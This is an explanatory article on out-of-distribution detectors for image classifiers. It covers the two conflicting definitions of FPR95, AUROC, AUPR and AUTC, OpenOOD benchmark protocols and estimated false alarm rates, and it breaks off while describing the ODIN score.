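# The high false positive rate of out-of-distribution detectors

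## What a detector does and how its false positive rate is measured

An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether each new input to a trained machine-learning model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Inputs that do are called inliers, or in-distribution inputs, and all others are outliers, or out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The detector flags likely outliers so that the system can pass them to a person or fall back on a cautious default instead of acting on the model's prediction. A flagged inlier is a false alarm. Detectors set strictly enough to catch nearly all outliers commonly flag a large share of inliers too, and this has remained true through a decade of new methods.

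Detectors are needed because a classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when the input belongs to none of them. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model that was trained to recognise certain skin lesions and then, in a clinic, is given a different skin condition or skin with no lesion. The model will still classify it as one of the lesions it was trained on, possibly with high confidence.

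### From an image to a score

Most research on the problem uses image classifiers, and this section uses a small one, trained on CIFAR-10, as its example. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, birds and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The trained neural network's layers turn a new image into a vector of numbers in the last hidden layer, called the features. The network uses the features to compute one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into ten probabilities that sum to one, and the network predicts the class with the largest probability. A photograph of a house number belongs to none of the ten classes, but softmax still divides the full probability among them.

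*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the second version of a large benchmark suite for detectors, follows the usual rule that an image is an outlier if its true class is not among the classifier's classes. An image of an apple or a mountain is therefore an outlier for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. A change in which classes appear is called semantic shift. A change in how the same classes look, through blur, drawing style or a different camera, is called covariate shift. Covariate shift does not make an image an outlier under the usual rule, so a blurry photo of a dog is not an outlier for CIFAR-10, which has a dog class.

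Outliers also vary in how hard they are to detect. Near-OOD images resemble the inliers, and far-OOD images plainly differ from them. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues place two other collections of object photographs in the near group, and digits, textures and scenery in the far group. One of the near collections is CIFAR-100, which has a class for pickup trucks. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) point out in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* that CIFAR-10 has automobiles and trucks but no pickups. A detector for CIFAR-10 therefore has to flag pickups as outliers while accepting other trucks as inliers.

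The detector reduces each image to one number, the outlier score, where a higher value means a more likely outlier. It then compares the score S(x) of image x with a threshold t:

flag x if S(x) > t; otherwise accept x.

The simplest score in wide use comes from Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel (2017), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It takes the largest of the softmax probabilities and reverses the sign. An image that the network calls a truck with probability 0.98 scores −0.98. An image whose best class reaches only 0.40 scores −0.40, which is higher and so more suspect. This is a post-hoc method: it needs only the outputs of a classifier that already exists, with no retraining. (Many papers score in the opposite direction, with high values for ordinary inputs. The difference is cosmetic, and every score below runs from ordinary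 to suspect.)

A threshold can produce two kinds of error. Inliers that score above it cause false alarms, and outliers that score below it are missed. Lowering the threshold catches more outliers but also causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. If the scores of the two groups overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of outliers caught, on the vertical axis, against the share of inliers flagged, on the horizontal axis, at every threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is above every score and the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where the detector flags everything. A perfect detector's curve goes straight up to the top left corner and then across the top. A detector that assigns scores at random produces a diagonal line.

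The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the field's main metric, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found no paper on the subject that left it out. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn outlier scores higher than a randomly drawn inlier, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but unhelpful to anyone who has to run one, because a deployed detector makes its errors at a particular threshold. Most papers therefore also report FPR95, an error rate at one fixed point on the curve.

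### Two quantities called FPR95

FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". The true positive rate is the share of real positives that a test classifies as positive, and the false positive rate is the share of real negatives that it classifies as positive. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Its meaning depends on which class is defined as positive. In medicine, the positive cases are the ones with the disease, so by analogy outliers would be positive. But a detector can equally well be a test for membership in the distribution, in which case inliers are positive.

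With outliers as the positive class, FPR95 is the false alarm rate at 95% detection:

P(S(inlier) > t), where t is the threshold at which P(S(outlier) > t) = 95%.

With inliers as the positive class, it is the missed-outlier rate at 95% acceptance:

P(S(outlier) ≤ u), where u is the threshold at which P(S(inlier) ≤ u) = 95%.

The first formula fixes the share of outliers caught at 95% and measures the share of ordinary inputs flagged. The second fixes the false alarm rate at 5% and measures the share of outliers missed. The two rates correspond to points near opposite ends of the ROC curve. The false alarm rate is the curve's horizontal position where its height reaches 95%, which is far to the right for a weak detector. The missed-outlier rate is the curve's distance from the top at 5% on the horizontal axis, near the left edge. A random detector scores 95% on both. AUROC is the same whichever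 class is called positive, because swapping the classes also reverses the direction of the score and leaves the chance that an outlier outranks an inlier unchanged.

Both definitions appeared early in the literature. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), who introduced the ODIN score in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, defined the rate as the probability that an outlier is accepted as an inlier when the detector accepts 95% of inliers. Their best-known result, a drop in FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a CIFAR-10 classifier, therefore means that the detector missed fewer outliers. A year later Hendrycks and colleagues, whose Outlier Exposure method trains the classifier on sample outliers, defined FPR95 as the probability that an inlier raises a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of outliers. They chose this definition because a detector that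 catches nearly all anomalies with few false alarms is very useful in practice.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues documented the mismatch in 2023. They list ODIN and the first version of OpenOOD among the works that treat inliers as positive, and ViM, a 2022 scoring method, among those that treat outliers as positive. They note that FPR95 in OpenOOD and FPR95 in the ViM paper are different metrics. Some papers do not state which class is positive.

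Later authors borrow OpenOOD's protocol, but the papers for its first version and version 1.5 treat different classes as positive. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) take inliers as positive when they explain AUROC and the precision-recall measure described below, but define FPR95 without naming a class. If inliers are positive there too, their FPR95 is the missed-outlier rate, which is how Humblot-Renaux and colleagues classify it. In the paper for version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as positive, citing general practice in machine learning and the 2017 baseline paper of Hendrycks and Gimpel, although Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list that baseline paper among those with inliers as positive. The public leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), went online with the release of version 1.5, so an FPR95 from that release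 should be a false alarm rate. A table that takes one method's FPR95 from a 2022 source and another's from a later one may therefore be comparing two different measures. The label is the same for both, so only the code behind each number can show which one was used.

The field did not agree on one definition afterwards either. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues called it a convention to treat outliers as the positive class. The same year, *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* described the conventional framework as using the opposite definition, the rate at which outliers are wrongly accepted when 95% of inliers are accepted.

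Papers from 2026 still draw on both traditions. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) follows the OpenOOD protocol and flags an input when its score exceeds the threshold. This suggests that its FPR95 is the false alarm rate, though the passage that introduces the metric names no positive class. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) reports FPR at 95% TPR alongside detection error, AUROC and two precision-recall areas. The ODIN paper reports the same metrics, which suggests that this FPR is the missed-outlier rate. However, the two papers seem to define detection error differently. In the ODIN paper, Liang and colleagues define it as the plain average of the two error rates at the 95% point, so an FPR95 of 30.5% would give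 a detection error of about 17.8%. The 2026 table pairs 30.5% with 8.8%, presumably because it reports another metric with the same name, the smallest error at any threshold.

Software libraries also differ in which error rate they report as FPR95. In pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, outliers carry the label 1 and inliers the label 0, so the function returns the false alarm rate. Its documentation cites the ODIN paper for an explanation of the metric, but that paper defines the missed-outlier rate. The detectors library reverses the labels and returns the missed-outlier rate. A researcher who ran the same scores through both libraries would get two values of FPR95, both correctly computed. deel-ai's documentation gives outliers the label 1 by default. TorchUncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.classification.fpr* makes the user specify the positive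 label, which is probably the safest design.

### How far apart the two can be

The ambiguity makes no difference when the score distributions of inliers and outliers are mirror images of each other, but it can matter otherwise. For example, suppose the outlier scores of inliers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of outliers follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and the same standard deviation. The AUROC is 76%. To catch 95% of outliers, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations below their mean, at −0.645, and 74% of inliers score above it. To accept 95% of inliers instead, the threshold has to be at 1.645, and 74% of outliers score below it.

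For outliers with mean m and standard deviation s, and with Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution below z, the three measures are:

AUROC = Φ(m / √(1 + s²))

False alarm rate at 95% detection = Φ(1.645s − m)

Missed-outlier rate at 95% acceptance = Φ((1.645 − m) / s)

| Outlier scores (inliers: mean 0, s.d. 1) | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% detection | Missed-outlier rate at 95% acceptance |
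|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, s.d. 1 | 76% | 74% | 74% |
| Mean 2, s.d. 1 | 92% | 36% | 36% |
| Mean 3.29, s.d. 1 | 99% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean 2, s.d. 2 | 81% | 90% | 43% |
| Mean 3.16, s.d. 2 | 92% | 55% | 22% |

The first three rows show how high AUROC must be for the false positive rate to be low. A detector that correctly ranks 92 in 100 outlier-inlier pairs still flags more than a third of ordinary inputs when it is set to detect 95% of outliers. Reducing that rate to 5% requires an AUROC of about 99%.

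In the fourth row the outliers are more spread out. Many score very high, but the lowest 5% score as low as ordinary inliers. To catch 95% of the outliers, the threshold has to drop to −1.29, and 90% of inliers score above that. For the missed-outlier rate, the threshold stays at 1.645, the value that 5% of inliers exceed, and more than half of the outliers score above it. The same score on the same images therefore has an FPR95 of either 90% or 43%, depending on which rate is reported. The second and fifth rows have the same AUROC, but their false alarm rates differ by 19 points.

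The false alarm rate at 95% detection therefore depends on the outliers that look most like inliers, and a fairly small group of them can make it high. Suppose a detector scores nine in ten outliers above every inlier, while the remaining tenth have the same score distribution as inliers. Its AUROC is 95%, because AUROC averages over all outlier-inlier pairs and the hard tenth lowers it by only five points. To reach 95% detection, the detector must catch half of that tenth, so its threshold must be at the median inlier score, where it flags 50% of inliers. Its missed-outlier rate at 95% acceptance is 9.5%.

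The FPR95 of a real network can be higher or lower than equal normal curves would give. For the CIFAR-10 classifier in the ODIN paper, the softmax baseline has an AUROC of 95.3% against Tiny ImageNet images. Equal normal curves with that AUROC would give an FPR95 of 23%, but Liang and colleagues measured a missed-outlier rate of 34.7%. ODIN itself, with an AUROC of 99.1% and a missed-outlier rate of 4.3%, comes close to the third row of the table. For the same baseline on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues report an average AUROC of 89.3% and a false alarm rate of 34.9%, where equal curves would give about 46%. However, an average over several outlier datasets need not follow any single curve.

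The most extreme case in the ODIN paper involves random noise. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, the softmax baseline has an AUROC of 82.0% against cropped Tiny ImageNet images and misses 66.6% of them at 95% acceptance. Against images of pure Gaussian noise, the AUROC is slightly better, at 84.3%, but the baseline misses 99.2% of the images, which is worse than guessing. Something like this happens when the outliers receive similar scores. Suppose every noise image received the same score, more suspect than about 84% of inliers but less suspect than the top 5%. A threshold that accepts 95% of inliers would then let all the noise through. The AUROC would still be rather good, because a threshold just below that score would catch all the noise and flag only about 16% of inliers.

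Humblot-Renaux and colleagues make the same point with simulated scores. Three of their detectors have the same AUROC, 84.7%. One has a false alarm rate of 46% and a missed-outlier rate of 80%, while another has a false alarm rate of 61% and a missed-outlier rate of 46%. The ranking of these two detectors depends on which of the two rates a paper reports as FPR95.

### What AUPR and AUTC add

Neither of the FPR95 rates depends on how common outliers are, but the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) does. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags. The curve plots precision against recall over all thresholds.

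Hendrycks and colleagues test with one outlier for every five inliers. In that mixture, a detector that catches 95% of outliers at a false positive rate of 34.9% flags 0.95 outliers for every 1.75 inliers, so about 35% of its flags are correct. With equal numbers of outliers and inliers, 73% would be correct at the same threshold. Precision falls as outliers become rarer, but AUROC and FPR95 don't change. AUPR does fall, so it means little unless the mixture is also reported. At one outlier to five inliers, an uninformative detector has an AUPR of about 17%, while the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10 averages an AUPR of 59.2% and an AUROC of 89.3%.

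The choice of positive class matters here too, but the two versions have separate names. AUPR-Out treats outliers as positive, and AUPR-In treats inliers as positive. In the simulations by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, the detector with the 46% and 80% error rates has an AUPR-In of 92.7% and an AUPR-Out of 63.9%.

AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so they don't measure how widely a detector separates inliers from outliers. If two detectors both rank every outlier above every inlier, they get perfect results on every order-based measure. But one might score inliers near 0 and outliers near 1, so that almost any threshold in between works, while the other leaves only a tiny gap between the two groups. Most people would prefer to use the first, because the scores of new images won't fall exactly where those of the test images did.

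Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) to tell such detectors apart. It requires scores between 0 and 1. One curve shows the share of inliers flagged at each threshold in that range, and a second shows the share of outliers missed. AUTC is the average of the areas under the two curves. It is 0 for complete separation and 0.5 for scores that carry no information. Two of their simulated detectors with perfect AUROC have AUTCs of 0.05 and 0.43.

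A little calculus shows what the number contains. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the first curve equals the mean score of the inliers, and the area under the second equals one minus the mean score of the outliers. Hence

AUTC = ½ − ½ × (mean outlier score − mean inlier score).

AUTC thus measures the distance between two averages. It indicates how much room there is for a threshold, but very little about the few hard-to-detect outliers that determine the false alarm rate at 95% detection. Rescaling the scores also changes AUTC, a limitation that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. The pytorch-ood library first has to rescale arbitrary scores to the range from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest scores in the test data, so a single image with an extreme score can shift the result. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues advise reporting AUTC together with error rates at a fixed threshold.

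### One threshold for each outlier dataset

A benchmark usually tests a detector against several outlier datasets separately, for example CIFAR-10 against house numbers and then CIFAR-10 against scenes. The threshold for measuring the false alarm rate at 95% detection depends on the outliers, so each dataset gets its own. The evaluation finds the threshold that catches 95% of house numbers, counts the false alarms, and then finds a new threshold for scenes. Someone who runs the detector in practice has to use one threshold for all outliers, because they arrive mixed together and without warning.

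Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared thresholds fitted to each outlier dataset with a single fixed threshold, using two CIFAR-10 models. On the first model, they used the ODIN detector. When they fitted its threshold to each dataset so that false alarms and misses were equally frequent, the error rate was 4.7% on Tiny ImageNet and 18.5% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. With one threshold that flagged 5% of inliers, ODIN missed 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet, 11.4% of LSUN, a dataset of scenes, and 50.9% of SVHN. A lower threshold, set with CIFAR-100 as a stand-in for unknown outliers, cut the misses on SVHN to 17.0% but raised false alarms on inliers to 19.6%. Catching 95% of SVHN would raise false alarms further. The second model, SNGP, has a different kind of output layer, and at 5% false alarms it missed 5.0% of SVHN and 14.1% of Tiny ImageNet, so it is hard to predict which dataset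 a given threshold will handle badly.

Averaging false alarm rates over datasets, as Hendrycks and colleagues do in their main table, can understate how many inliers a detector flags in use. Suppose a benchmark has three outlier datasets whose scores follow the first three rows of the table above. Their false alarm rates at 95% detection are 74%, 36% and 5%, which average 38%. No single threshold catches 95% of the outliers while flagging only 38% of inliers. A threshold that catches 95% of all the outliers, pooled in equal numbers, flags 55% of inliers and misses about 13% of the hardest dataset. A threshold that catches at least 95% of each dataset must be set for the hardest one, so it flags 74% of inliers even if no hard outlier ever appears.

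The missed-outlier rate at 95% acceptance does not have this problem. Its threshold depends only on the inliers, which the operator has, so the threshold is the same for every outlier dataset and the operator can set it before any outliers arrive. The operator still does not know how many outliers will get through.

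## How high the rate is on the standard benchmarks

A detector's false positive rate depends on which images serve as inliers and which as outliers. The OpenOOD benchmark fixes both, and papers from March and October 2026 still follow its protocol. When the outliers resemble the inliers, the best post-hoc detectors in its main comparison have an FPR95 of very roughly 40% for CIFAR-10 and 70% for ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 image categories. When the outliers plainly differ from the inliers, the rate falls to about 20% or 30% on most of the benchmarks. These figures are estimates from published AUROCs, for reasons given below.

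### The inliers and outliers in OpenOOD

OpenOOD v1.5 has four standard tests, each named after the dataset that supplies its inliers. CIFAR-100 has images as small as those in CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes. ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million larger training photographs, and ImageNet-200 has only 200 of its categories, so experiments on it take less compute.

| Inliers | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
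| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard contains 49,000 images in 980 categories from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes the ImageNet-1K categories. NINCO contains 5,879 hand-picked images. Among the far sets, iNaturalist contains nature photographs, Textures contains images of surface patterns, and OpenImage-O contains varied photographs from the Open Images collection. For the CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they showed things from the inlier classes.

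The near and far groups are based on what the images show for CIFAR, but not for ImageNet. ImageNet's thousand categories are so varied that image content didn't separate the outlier sets clearly, so Zhang and colleagues grouped them by how well existing detectors performed on them. Error rates on ImageNet's near group are therefore high partly because of how the group was defined. Some outlier sets are consistently hard, but the grouping isn't evidence that they are hard because they resemble the inliers.

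The grouping of outlier datasets also changed between versions of OpenOOD. In the first version, Yang and colleagues counted iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near-OOD for ImageNet, and Textures, handwritten digits and house numbers as far-OOD. Version 1.5 moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O to the far group and added SSB-hard and NINCO as the near group. The AUROC of one detector, KNN, fell from 80.8% to 71.1% on near-OOD and from 98.0% to 90.2% on far-OOD. Both versions used a ResNet-50 classifier, so most of the drop probably comes from the change of outliers. Near-OOD results from 2022 are therefore not comparable with those from 2023 or later.

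### Separate outliers for training, tuning and testing

Some detectors use outliers before the test. Outlier Exposure trains the classifier on them, and many post-hoc methods use them to choose settings, such as the number of neighbours in KNN. If the same kinds of outlier appear in the test, the detector no longer has to recognise anything unfamiliar. OpenOOD v1.5 therefore requires the training, validation and test outliers to come from different categories.

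Zhang and colleagues built the training outliers for CIFAR from the 800 ImageNet-1K categories that are not in Tiny ImageNet. They removed 203 categories related to CIFAR classes according to WordNet, a database of word meanings, which left 597. For validation, they held out 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 categories. The ImageNet-200 benchmark uses the other 800 ImageNet-1K categories as training outliers. The ImageNet-1K benchmark has no training outliers, because images that overlap with neither the inliers nor the test outliers are hard to find.

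The validation outliers for both ImageNet tests are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, whose remaining images form one of the far test sets. A detector tuned on them is therefore partly tested on images from the same source. The effect seems negligible when only one number is tuned. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) reports that choosing a single constant this way did not inflate the results, although more flexible fits mostly learned to recognise the particular outlier dataset.

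The first OpenOOD didn't separate the outliers in this way. It used the whole Tiny ImageNet training set as training outliers, even though Tiny ImageNet was also one of the test sets. Yang and colleagues noted that this training set also contained some in-distribution images, so Outlier Exposure was learning to treat those as outliers. On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure had a near-OOD AUROC of 76.4%, below the softmax baseline's 86.9%. With the cleaned training outliers of version 1.5, it reached 94.8%, the highest near-OOD result for CIFAR-10 in the main comparison.

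Stricter rules can also make a method look worse. ODIN had an AUROC of 99.1% for a CIFAR-10 classifier in its own paper, where its authors used test outliers to choose its settings. In version 1.5, its near-OOD AUROC for CIFAR-10 is 82.9%, below the 88.0% of the softmax baseline it was designed to improve on. The two tests also used different classifiers and outliers, so the tuning can't explain the whole drop. Zhang and colleagues also left out two older outlier sets whose images contain obvious artifacts, because a detector could succeed by spotting the artifacts.

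### Rates on the four tests

Both OpenOOD papers print AUROCs and leave the FPR95 values to online spreadsheets. An AUROC can be converted into an approximate FPR95 by assuming that inlier and outlier scores follow normal curves of equal width, as in the first three rows of the earlier table:

FPR95 ≈ Φ(1.645 − √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With equal curves the two meanings of FPR95 coincide, so the estimate applies to either.

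The table below applies the formula to the AUROCs that Zhang and colleagues report for the softmax baseline and for the best post-hoc method in each group. KNN and RMDS measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. MLS and TempScale use the logits, ViM combines logits and features, and ASH simplifies the network's internal activations before the network computes the logits.

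| Inliers, outlier group | Baseline AUROC | Baseline FPR95 (estimate) | Best post-hoc method | Its AUROC | Its FPR95 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.0% | 49% | KNN | 90.6% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.7% | 41% | ViM | 93.5% | 31% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.3% | 67% | MLS | 81.1% | 66% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.8% | 71% | RMDS | 82.9% | 62% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.3% | 61% | TempScale | 83.7% | 60% |
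| ImageNet-200, far | 90.1% | 43% | ASH | 93.9% | 29% |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 76.0% | 74% | ASH | 78.2% | 71% |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 85.2% | 57% | ASH | 95.7% | 21% |

Each estimate could be wrong by ten points or more, like the earlier estimates for the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10. Each AUROC here is also an average over two to four datasets, which the formula treats as a single dataset.

A weaker assumption, that the ROC curve flattens as it rises, still gives a useful lower limit. ROC curves usually have this shape, which means that each further reduction of the threshold catches fewer additional outliers per additional inlier flagged. For any such curve, both versions of FPR95 are at least 1.95 − 2 × AUROC. If ASH's curve has this shape, its near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K implies an FPR95 of at least 39%. The true figure is probably well above that, since only a curve made of two straight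 lines would reach the limit.

The table shows much more progress on far-OOD than on near-OOD. On ImageNet-1K, the estimated far-OOD rate falls from 57% for the 2017 baseline to 21% for ASH, while the near-OOD rate only falls from 74% to 71%. On ImageNet-200 and CIFAR-100, the best near-OOD method performs almost the same as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues also found that, across methods on ImageNet-1K, near-OOD results improved along with far-OOD results but more slowly. Changing how the classifier was trained helped somewhat more. The highest near-OOD AUROC they report for ImageNet-1K is 82.2%, for ASH on a network trained with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each training image. That still corresponds to an FPR95 of about 63%.

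No single detector achieves all the lowest rates in the table. ASH has the best result in three of the four ImageNet rows, but on CIFAR-10 its AUROC is 75.3% for near-OOD and 78.5% for far-OOD, far below the baseline. KNN is the best method on near-OOD for CIFAR-10 but falls below the baseline on near-OOD for ImageNet-1K. Someone with a new set of inliers can't tell from the table which method to choose.

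Results from 2026 fit the same pattern. Yahiaoui and colleagues tested their bounding-box score on the CIFAR classifiers that OpenOOD supplies. In its default form, the score has a near-OOD AUROC of 90.7% for CIFAR-10, almost exactly what KNN achieved in the 2023 comparison. On far-OOD it does better than the older post-hoc methods, with AUROCs of 94.5% for CIFAR-10 and 88.0% for CIFAR-100. Its estimated far-OOD FPR95 for CIFAR-100 is 49%, compared with 62% for RMDS. But its near-OOD AUROC for CIFAR-100 is only 77.5%, which is below the softmax baseline and corresponds to an FPR95 of about 72%.

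One of their experiments suggests why gains on far-OOD don't carry over to near-OOD. They computed the score from the last hidden layer alone, then added features from progressively earlier layers, which respond more to edges, colours and fine texture. Adding the last three convolutional layers raised the far-OOD AUROC for CIFAR-100 from 83.5% to 90.0% but lowered the near-OOD AUROC from 79.6% to 77.1%. Far-OOD images such as digits and surface patterns differ from CIFAR-100 in low-level detail, but near-OOD images don't, so the earlier layers add mostly noise when near-OOD images are compared with the inliers.

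Lee and Kang tested a wider range of classifiers, 11 for ImageNet-1K and 6 for CIFAR-100. Their VarRatio score needs no outliers and has no settings to tune. It improved on Mahalanobis++, a 2025 method based on the distance to the nearest class mean, for 16 of the 17 classifiers. Its average AUROC was 89.1% on ImageNet-1K and 80.8% on CIFAR-100, which corresponds to FPR95s of about 46% and 66%. In the 2023 comparison, ASH's AUROC averaged 88.7% over the five ImageNet-1K outlier sets. The classifiers differ, so this is only a rough measure of progress, but the average has changed little.

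### What an average over datasets hides

A detector's average FPR95 may be far from its rate on any of the datasets behind it. ASH on ImageNet-1K has an estimated FPR95 of 71% on the two near-OOD sets and 21% on the three far-OOD sets. The mean of those two figures is 46%, while weighting all five sets equally gives 41%. A hospital or factory that encounters only one of these kinds of outlier would get a rate 20 or 30 points away from 41%. The five-set average also depends on how many sets of each kind the benchmark contains. Adding a sixth set as easy as the far group would lower it to about 38% with no change in the detector.

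Averages within a group also hide differences between datasets. OpenOOD gives each dataset the same weight, even though SSB-hard has eight times as many images as NINCO. If the near-OOD images were pooled instead, SSB-hard would account for 89% of the result. Both choices are valid, but neither mixture necessarily resembles the outliers that a deployed system will encounter.

Outliers labeled "far" are not always easier to detect than those labeled "near". For CIFAR-100, the softmax baseline does worse on the far group (77.8% AUROC) than on the near group (80.3%). Digits and textures look nothing like the inliers to a person, but the classifier often assigns them high confidence. Readers therefore need the false positive rate for each outlier dataset to know how a detector will behave.

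### The claim of 60% to 96%

Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) report much higher false positive rates in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*. They write that setting the threshold for a 95% true positive rate can lead to rates "ranging from 60 to 96%", and they credit the first version of OpenOOD for this observation.

The range is the share of outliers that detectors miss when the threshold is set to accept 95% of inliers. Without that definition, the claim could be read to mean that detectors flag most ordinary inputs, when at this threshold they flag only 5% of inliers. Vishwakarma and colleagues treat inliers as the positive class, so a false positive is an outlier that the detector accepts. They chose this definition because they consider a missed outlier the more dangerous error. In their example, a system that reads brain scans should send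 a doubtful scan to an expert rather than assign it a diagnosis it was trained on.

The range can't describe the whole benchmark. It is given without a detector, inlier set or outlier set, and the OpenOOD paper reports only AUROCs, but those AUROCs limit how high the missed-outlier rate can be. If a detector misses a share r of outliers while flagging 5% of inliers, its AUROC is at most 1 − 0.05r, even if it catches every outlier once it flags slightly more inliers. Yang and colleagues report average far-OOD AUROCs for ImageNet of 98.0% for KNN and 98.4% for ViM, so these detectors missed at most 40% and 32% of the far outliers on average, well below 60%.

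A range of 60% to 96% is plausible for the harder tests and weaker methods. Assuming equal normal curves, missed-outlier rates of 60% and 96% correspond to AUROCs of about 84% and 47%, and the paper by Yang and colleagues contains many results in between. The softmax baseline has a near-OOD AUROC of 69.3% on ImageNet, which suggests a missed-outlier rate of about 82%. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance has a near-OOD AUROC of 51.4% on CIFAR-100, which suggests a rate of about 94%. The range is best read as missed-outlier rates for bad cases on the 2022 benchmark, not as false-alarm rates or the range for current detectors.

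### Outside image classification

The false positive rate can be lower when the normal data is narrow. The first version of OpenOOD also included MVTec-AD, an industrial inspection test with 15 categories. For each category, a separate detector learns from images without defects and must then find defective items in new images. PatchCore, which compares each image with stored features of normal images, had an AUROC of 98.0%. DRÆM, which reconstructs the image and looks for differences, had an AUROC of 97.0%, equivalent to an FPR95 of about 16%. DRÆM did worse with CIFAR-10 as the inliers, with an AUROC of 77.3% on near-OOD and 83.3% on far-OOD.

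A detector for one manufactured product has to learn a much smaller range of normal appearances than one for ten classes of photographs, and the much lower estimated rate is consistent with that. However, the tests also differ in their outliers, since a scratch on a metal part is a different sort of outlier from a photograph of an unknown animal.

Agents that act over time pose a different difficulty, because an input can be ordinary in itself and abnormal only in relation to what came before. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) provides a benchmark for this case. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) lands a simulated spacecraft in the LunarLander-v3 environment. The benchmark introduces nine kinds of anomaly, and eight detectors give every time step an outlier score.

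Anomalies in the observations are added after a flight has been recorded, which leaves an otherwise identical clean copy for comparison. Faults in the actions or the physics have to be introduced during a live flight, because the agent reacts to them, which changes the rest of the flight. The detectors are trained only on clean flights and include a Mahalanobis distance, an autoencoder that flags whatever it reconstructs badly, and models that predict the next state from the current state and action.

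Mittag and colleagues compare scores after the start of an anomaly with clean scores from the same time steps. Matching the time steps matters for the false positive rate because a detector's scores may rise or fall over a normal flight. If scores normally rose towards the landing, comparing late anomalous steps with early clean ones would make the detector look better than it is.

The results varied widely with the type of anomaly. Several detectors identified corrupted observations and abrupt changes of regime with high accuracy, but delayed observations and faults in how the craft responds to actions remained difficult to detect, even with the matched comparison. These hard cases are somewhat like near-OOD images. A delayed observation is a normal reading that arrives late, so a detector that examines each reading separately has little evidence of the anomaly.

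A false alarm rate also matters more for an agent than for an image classifier, because the detector makes a decision at every step. At 5% per step, a normal flight of 200 steps would set off ten false alarms on average. For one of the prediction-based detectors, Mittag and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score on held-out normal data. This keeps false alarms rare, but the detector misses any anomaly that scores below the highest-scoring normal step.

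## The case for better scores on a trained classifier

Detectors may have high false positive rates because they don't use all the information in the trained classifier. To tell a thousand kinds of object apart, a network must learn features that respond to fur, wheels, leaves and much else. An unfamiliar object should produce an unusual combination of these features, even if the network labels it with confidence. If so, detectors need a better formula for turning the network's logits or features into an outlier score, and the network doesn't need retraining.

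*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) points out that the best classifiers often come from pretraining on large datasets, some of which are not public, so most users can't retrain them. A post-hoc score needs no retraining and leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues found that post-hoc scores on ordinary classifiers beat methods that change the training objective, although those methods often did better on the two CIFAR tests.

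### Scores from the logits

The 2017 baseline uses only the largest softmax probability. If f₁, …, f_C are the logits for image x, its outlier score is

S(x) = −max_i exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j).

Training raises the probability of the correct class on inliers. It does not do this for an image that belongs to no class, so that image's largest probability should usually be lower. But softmax loses information because it depends only on the differences between logits. The logits (5, 3, 1) and (15, 13, 11) give identical probabilities, although the network responded much more strongly in the second case. Softmax also saturates, so the largest probability is almost exactly 1 whether the top logit leads the others by 10 or by 20.

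ODIN changes the baseline in two ways. Liang and colleagues first divide every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax. For large T, the largest probability is approximately

(1/C) × (1 + (f_max − f_mean) / T),

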